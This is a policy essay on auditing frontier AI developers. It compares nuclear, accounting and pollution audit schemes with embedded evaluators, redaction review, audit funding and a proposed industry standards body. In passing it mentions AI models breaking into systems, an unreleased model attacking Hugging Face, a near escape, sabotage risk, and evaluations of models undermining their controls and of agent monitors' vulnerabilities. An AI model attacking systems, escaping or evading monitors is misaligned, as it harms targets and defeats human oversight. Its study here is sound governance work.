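Peer pressure alone was not always enough. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's management in private for years. It had more effect after the shutdown, when it took its complaints to the company's board and the top executives left.

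Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but his judgement is hard to test. Every operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem in industries with few companies. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement was due to INPO. INPO has a better reputation than the accountants' scheme, but its effects have been measured much less.

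### Which conditions AI developers meet

Four conditions help to explain why these schemes turned out so differently. AI developers fully meet none of them yet.

| | Accounting before 2002 | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Weak, since firms competed for clients | A shared reputation | Shared reputation, insurance and liability | A shared threat of regulation, but intense competition |
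| Sanctions | Loss of clients | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Higher premiums, shame and referral to the regulator | None between companies |
| Regulator in reserve | The SEC, with an oversight board that the profession paid for | A regulator for emissions, but not for the code | The NRC, with its own inspectors | Scattered powers and few inspectors |
| Competent reviewers | Practising auditors | None at first, certifiers later | INPO's staff and people from other plants | Skilled staff, but few of them and no agreed standards |

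AI developers share some of one another's risks. The White House accord followed break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a catastrophe at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But customers who lose faith in one developer can switch to another the same day, so a company can gain from a scandal at a rival, unless the scandal is bad enough to alarm legislators. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators sold electricity in protected territories and could not take a neighbour's customers.

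A joint insurer could bring the developers' interests closer together. If five developers agreed to cover one another's liabilities equally, and a model from one of them caused $10 billion of damage, each of the other four would have to pay $2 billion. Each developer would therefore want to know beforehand how the others tested their models. Premiums would be hard to set, because nobody has good estimates of how likely such an event is.

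A shared reputation binds companies together less strongly than shared costs do. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, without changing what the members do. AI developers that join a cross-audit scheme mainly to calm the public would also be tempted to improve their reputation without changing their practices.

Cross-auditing between AI developers has almost no sanctions behind it. A developer that refused a cross-audit, or ignored its findings, would break no agreement and face no penalty. Developers might struggle to punish one another, because competition law often limits the penalties an industry can impose on its members. Penalties would probably have to come from an insurer, a regulator or large customers. Clients punished bad audit firms, so a bank or government department that buys AI services could reasonably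 ask to see a supplier's latest cross-audit.

The American government can act drastically against an AI company, as its export controls on two Anthropic models showed. But it has no agency that routinely inspects AI companies and can withdraw their licences, as the NRC can with nuclear plants. State attorneys general can sue, but usually only after the harm. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who are independent enough to punish a company and know it well enough to tell when it deserves punishment. Until there is such a body, a rival that finds something alarming in a cross-audit can tell the company or the newspapers, but has no obvious official to report it to.

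Competence is the condition that AI developers come closest to meeting. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each found real faults in the other's models within weeks. But AI reviewers have no equivalent of the established auditing standards that accountants could use to check one another's work. Nuclear operators could lend engineers to a neighbour's inspection without giving away much of commercial value, but a frontier developer could not.

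### Whether to publish the results

INPO's record is a reason to doubt that every audit should be published. A plant manager who expects a near miss to be reported in the newspaper or raised in court has a good reason not to mention it. In private, staff can admit mistakes and reviewers can be blunt. AI companies also have near misses, and an engineer may speak more freely about an agent that almost escaped if the account won't be used in a lawsuit.

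How much publication helps depends on who can act on the information. Companies choose their auditors, so they could use published reviews to decide which firm to hire. Households could not choose which reactor supplied their electricity, and the people with power over a bad plant (its owners, their insurer and the NRC) could learn about its problems in other ways. The NRC also publishes findings from its own inspections, so the public had some information even though INPO kept its reviews secret. If cross-audits of AI companies were confidential, the public would have very little information, because no agency publishes its own inspections of those companies.

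A reasonable compromise would be to publish an overall grade as soon as the audit ends, and to publish any serious fault that the company has not fixed by a deadline. Accounts of near misses could stay confidential, and the full report could go to a regulator once there is one. The PCAOB's rule gives firms a similar reason to fix faults quickly, but Lennox and Pittman's results suggest that withholding the grade was a mistake.

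Publishing a grade would make companies more guarded. Critics of the accountants' scheme warned that firms could hide problems by tidying their paperwork and coaching staff for reviewers' questions, and an AI company would have a strong incentive to do the same. Reviewers would need the original test logs as well as interviews, because logs are harder to manipulate than interview answers.

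## How outside evaluators are paid, given access and allowed to publish

An auditor who reads a company's original logs must also be free to report what they contain. That freedom depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, how much the auditor may see, and who decides what the published report says. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their first agreements with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, often for weeks or months. It is too early to measure how well those agreements work, but a group of economists has tested what happens in a much older kind of audit when firms no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

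### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. The other factories kept the old system.

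At the chosen factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also arranged back-checks, in which engineers remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Out of every 100 factories, 41 met the limit but auditors passed 93. Even if every factory they failed was a real violator, only 41 of the 93 passes (44%) were correct. A clean audit therefore raised the chance that a factory was compliant from 41% to at most 44%.

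Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard. If false passes for particulates fell by that much, they would drop from 52 in every 100 factories to about 10, and a factory that passed would have roughly an 80% chance of being compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been misreporting it because of how they were hired and paid.

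The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so a government that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller effect. Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could close them. Two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive, whereas engineers who measure dust twice can expect similar results. The experiment is still the best evidence that auditors report more honestly when the firms they audit can't reward them for leniency.

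### Who hires and pays AI evaluators

AI companies still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. OpenAI must approve each person that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to work there. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security or confidentiality problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, but a company could use it to keep out its most persistent critics.

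METR accepts no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. It relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But companies have given it non-public access and compute credits (free use of computing power), according to an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Transluce is not accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot either, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks.

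Free computing power gives an evaluator much less reason to go easy on a company than a fee that pays its salaries. But an evaluator needs the company's permission to test unreleased models, so even an unpaid one could lose access by annoying the company.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

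A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole would probably pass that test. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Anthropic could easily be the most important client for the managers at Faculty who run the project. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the models.

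Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has the weakest claim to independence of OpenAI's four assessors. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Zvi compares this to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should treat it as help for OpenAI's engineers rather than as an audit.

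### What evaluators may see

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", shortly after Anthropic had made the same promise. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give such access to METR. OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and says they support its commitments under the White House accord, which requires an external auditor or evaluator. Three of the agreements are specific enough to compare:

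| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are |
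| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to add on request |
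| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions | One report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |

METR has by far the broadest access of the three. Its staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, and Anthropic's managers have encouraged employees to work with them directly. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Any review it publishes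 while at that tier will have needed Anthropic's approval.

METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

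Transluce wrote that its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access during the work, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good way to handle limited access, because readers can see where the auditor wanted to look and couldn't. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Zvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main job of an embedded evaluator. Their work will produce useful evidence about models and tests. But if OpenAI released a model without running a test that its safety framework requires, none of the four would necessarily be looking for that. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so it could support a higher AI Assurance Level than any of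 the OpenAI pilots.

### Who controls the report

Shortly before these announcements, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR responded on 14 October with a proposal that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms, announced the next day, meet much of this proposal. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

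OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

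The limits on Transluce are stricter in one important respect. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so Transluce couldn't publish a similar finding. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

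OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay gives a company time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it. But if a report on a model's dangers comes out 60 days after the model goes on sale, customers will have relied on the company's own account until then. It would be better to allow delays only for specific flaws and publish the overall conclusion on time.

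### How METR judges redactions

Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. METR reduces this problem in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by reading the redacted text and giving an opinion on whether Anthropic should have redacted it.

METR (2026) reviewed the redactions in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text. METR judged the redactions on four criteria, including their general nature and scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It also tried to mark each of its own conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) listed the types of evidence Anthropic shared and noted that much of it was already in the public version.

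For a later report on automated research and development, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic also gave METR a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone can see whether METR softened its criticism after talking to Anthropic.

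A reviewer's opinion on a company's redactions helps readers judge whether the hidden text matters. In an invented example, a company redacts 100 passages, 20 of which would change a reader's mind about the risk. The reviewer reads them all and objects to 16 of those 20 and to 4 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 4 of the 80 passages without an objection hide something important, so a reader can put the chance that such a passage matters at 5%, down from 20%. If the company could also delete the reviewer's objections, every passage would appear without one and the chance would stay at 20%.

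In the report on its four-company pilot in early 2026, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

Public and private versions can differ subtly. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out most of Anthropic's doubt, which readers learned about only because METR had seen both versions. Brinsa objects that the public still got a verdict without the evidence. Readers of such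 a review have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Much of what an evaluator learns comes from talking to staff. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that OpenAI let examine its internal records of the attack.

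The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Wang, OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it.

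OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi was sceptical of OpenAI's account but accepted that a company may have legal or ethical reasons not to publish more, so outsiders can't settle who is right.

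The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if OpenAI was right, because engineers who are unsure what they are allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to embed evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

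The November agreements set clearer but restrictive rules on whom evaluators may talk to. OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo Research can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo Research, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers so. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the pre-approved list.

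Requiring confirmation protects the company from published gossip. It also gives the company early warning of what its staff have revealed, so an employee could reasonably worry about being identified. The private interviews METR proposes would deal with this better, especially if the contract also barred the company from punishing anyone for honest answers. All three researchers have criticised OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

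### Small teams and close ties

Evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first offered them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The team had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their report nevertheless showed the public how large the attack had been.

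In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of them, with rotating staff. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

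Six people can find common problems by reading a random sample of records, though Krell is right that they can't read everything. If a company has tens of thousands of test records and 1% of them show a problem it hasn't reported, evaluators who read 300 at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those records. If only one record in 1,000 shows a problem, the chance drops to about 26%, so they will probably miss it. These figures hold only if the evaluators choose the records themselves. Targeted work by one skilled person can also help. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

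The community that studies AI risk is small, and evaluators and AI company employees know one another well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

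People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and evaluators who know frontier models well are attractive recruits for developers that can pay far more. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer such as Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses a similar temptation among American accountants by barring a firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top executives worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which is a sensible start. But so few people have the necessary skills that a strict ban on past or future employment with developers could leave evaluation organisations with hardly anyone to hire.

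METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. Staying independent will be harder when a finding could delay a valuable model, because the company will then have much more reason to push back.

### Other ways to pay for audits

Donations keep METR free of company money, but they are unlikely to pay for permanent teams inside every frontier developer. There are four main alternatives:

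| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Quick to arrange, and needs no new law | The auditor can lose income by reporting a fault |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | No company can cut off an auditor that criticises it | Someone independent has to run the fund |
| Taxpayers, through a public fund | The industry doesn't control the money | Budgets can change with the government |
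| An insurer | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |

When the audited company pays, the auditor's independence depends heavily on how many clients it has. An evaluator with 20 staff that earns 60% of its income from one developer would have to dismiss about 12 people if that developer left. If the developer supplied only 5% of its income, it would have to dismiss one. Large audit firms look safer by this measure, but the partners responsible for a big client can still depend on that client, and Arthur Andersen showed bad judgement about Enron despite its size.

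A levy on frontier developers would most closely resemble the central pool in Gujarat. If their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, enough to employ 200 evaluators at $500,000 each. The law would have to make payment compulsory and give an independent body control of the money. The American accountants' first oversight board lacked that protection, and the profession stopped paying it during a dispute. The body running the fund should also assign the evaluators, because a company that chose its own could still pick the most lenient one, even if it no longer paid them directly.

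A public fund could do the same job and would be easier to start, because a government can pay for a pilot before it passes a levy. The UK's AI Security Institute already provides some of METR's funding. But an evaluator funded only by one government might hesitate to criticise a developer that the government favours, or feel pressure to be harsh with one it dislikes.

An insurer has a financial reason to assess the risks it covers accurately, but it can lose no more than the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and an audit would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The audit would save the insurer $10 million on average, whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. For the public, the same audit would be worth $1 billion in the $100 billion case. An insurer would therefore pay for too little checking of the worst risks,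 and it would have little reason to publish what it found.

A compulsory levy with assigned evaluators is probably the best long-term choice. Too few evaluators are qualified now for random assignment to work well, so client payments and donations will have to fund evaluations in the meantime. Companies could at least pay for several years in advance, so that they can't punish an unwelcome report by withholding next year's money.

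### Where an evaluator does better than a rival

A rival developer doesn't need the audited company's money, and it has more skilled staff and computing power than any nonprofit. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, OpenAI would lose little, but METR would lose access it needs for its work. Peer reviews of American accounting firms also suggest that competitors report faults that other reviewers leave out. A rival may therefore be a better judge of how a model behaves once the model is on sale and anyone can test it.

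An independent evaluator is better suited than a rival developer to audits that rely on secret evidence. Anthropic has let METR into its offices and internal systems, but it would be unlikely to give OpenAI's engineers the same access. An evaluator doesn't sell a competing model, so it gains much less from exaggerating a fault, and the company has no rival models to attack in return. An evaluator can also examine several developers by the same method, although companies may insist on a separate team for each.

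Rivals could still supply some of the tests, as in the cross-audit scheme that uses a neutral body. Transluce can already use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, and a later contract could let it use a competitor's as well.

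## Who sets the common standard and checks the auditors

Even a well-funded evaluator with wide access needs a standard to measure a company against, and so far that has mostly been the company's own safety framework. Such an audit can show whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were as demanding as a rival's.

Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Each model completes 30 of 120 network-intrusion tasks when given five attempts per task, but only 15 when given one. Company A promises not to release a model that completes 24 or more tasks with five attempts at each. Company B sets the same limit but allows only one attempt. An honest auditor would fail A's model and pass B's. Customers who compared the verdicts would choose B, whose model is no safer, and A would have a reason to copy B's test.

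Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, instead of only validating the ones a company has picked. B could then no longer set itself an easy test. But two auditors might still choose different tests, and then their verdicts wouldn't be comparable either. The scoping review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) found little agreement even on what an auditor does. It covered documents about audits of whole AI systems, and more than half of them did not explicitly specify the auditor's role. The review suggests this reflects a lack of enforceable standards.

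*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI standards, which set requirements for systems or their developers, from audit standards, which set out how to conduct an audit. For example, a limit of 24 tasks within five attempts is an AI standard, while a rule that the auditor must receive the logs of every run is an audit standard. Auditors need both kinds of standard to reach comparable verdicts.

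### Certificates and accreditation

ISO and IEC, the international bodies that defined much of the vocabulary of auditing, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its work. Under the standard, an organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It also has to review a list of nearly 40 controls and write a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others.

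A company that wants an ISO certificate hires a certification body, because ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The body's auditors first review the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. They return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

Three layers of checking stand behind an accredited certificate:

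| Who checks | Whom they check | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The AI company's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| National accreditation body | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 |
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | The national accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how long an audit should take. An accreditation body such as UKAS in the United Kingdom reads a certification body's files and watches its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, usually every four years, and those that pass accept one another's accreditations.

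The chain therefore depends on a kind of peer review, and the reviewers could be tempted to judge one another leniently, as rival AI companies could in a cross-audit. EU law reduces the temptation by forbidding national accreditation bodies to compete with one another or make a profit, and it also requires the outcome of each evaluation to be published. AI companies could publish their results too, but they would still be competitors.

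An accredited certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has a working routine for managing AI risks within the scope printed on the certificate, which may be a single product or department. It isn't evidence that any particular model is safe, and accredited certification bodies must forbid their clients to use the mark in a way that suggests a product itself has been certified. Accreditation is voluntary, so a company can also buy a certificate from a body that no accreditor has checked.

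More seriously, ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies A and B could both obtain a certificate without changing their tests, as long as each had a documented process for choosing its test and followed it. The standard therefore makes companies' routines more alike but does little to make their safety thresholds comparable.

More specific standards are slow to write. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the AI Act's requirements into technical standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) predicted that this would take longer than writing the codes of practice to be used until the standards are ready.

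### Making publication a condition

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has to make its AI policy available to interested parties where appropriate. It can keep its risk criteria, statement of applicability and auditor's report private. ISO could change these rules, but it normally reviews a standard every five years, so the next routine review is due around 2028. National standards bodies would then have to agree on the new text.

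Building a stricter scheme on top of the existing standard would be quicker. The EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme already does this for environmental management. It includes the requirements of the international standard ISO 14001, but also makes companies publish an environmental statement that an independent verifier has checked. An equivalent for AI could require a developer to publish its safety framework, statement of applicability and risk criteria, with a summary of the auditor's findings. At each yearly visit, the auditor could check whether the published framework matched the one staff used, which outsiders can't do.

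Few companies would volunteer for a scheme that requires them to publish information. Only about 4,000 organisations take part in the EU's environmental scheme, which has this requirement, while companies around the world hold hundreds of thousands of ISO 14001 certificates. A company that can get a respectable certificate without publishing anything will usually do so, unless a government or a large customer insists on the scheme that requires publication.

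On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to publish and maintain safety and security frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties, which the government wants to include in its Australian AI Standards. The government hasn't yet published draft legislation, a start date or the thresholds that would determine which companies are covered.

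### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The largest American developers want to write common standards themselves. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers.

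In Hassabis's plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model that scored high enough on them as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as signs of deception. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train for. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Models below the threshold, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

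The White House was soon considering something similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a 17 July Bloomberg report on a FINRA-like proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first.

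Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for coordinated testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight.

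The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its planned work:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
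- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third task could address the problem of companies A and B if SAFA defined a common minimum for such promises. The planners haven't agreed on whether SAFA should also test models itself. The detailed accounts of the plan also don't mention members examining one another's systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed in a separate deal.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI foundation's board, were reportedly possible scientific advisers. 李 reports that some of the people under discussion had not yet been approached. Barnes would bring valuable experience, but METR audits Anthropic and would have to meet any qualifications SAFA set for auditors. If she took the role, she should stay out of decisions about which auditors qualify.

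As of early December 2026, SAFA appears not to have launched yet. One news aggregator has described it as launched, but the reports that cite people familiar with the matter give a target launch date of late 2026 or early 2027, and no reliable report of a launch seems to have followed.

### How the plan differs from FINRA

SAFA would be led by industry, as FINRA is, but for now no government regulator would oversee it. The SEC, the US markets regulator, supervises FINRA, must approve its rules and hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished. The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels loses most of its business.

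| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None for now |
| Membership or participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
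| Board | More public members than industry members | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. A member that disliked a finding might leave, and SAFA could do little except announce the departure.

Government supervision doesn't guarantee good work. Bernard Madoff ran a huge investment fraud for years from a brokerage that both the SEC and the industry's own regulator oversaw. But the SEC can at least force FINRA to change a weak rule, and must answer to Congress if it doesn't.

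The American government has no comparable supervisor for AI. The Commerce Department's testing centre, known until recently as CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The SEC spends roughly 200 times as much as the American centre. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. To supervise SAFA properly, the centre would need protection from political pressure and much more money.

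### What an industry body could do well

These weaknesses in government are also the best argument for an industry body. AI companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they own the computing power needed to do it. They could also act quickly, whereas an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, long enough for 12 of the quarterly updates that Hassabis suggests.

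Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach, and point to their success with earlier digital technologies. But they mean voluntary standards that many kinds of participants write by consensus in an open process. Private meetings among three companies to design a standards body are not such a process, although SAFA could still adopt one once it exists.

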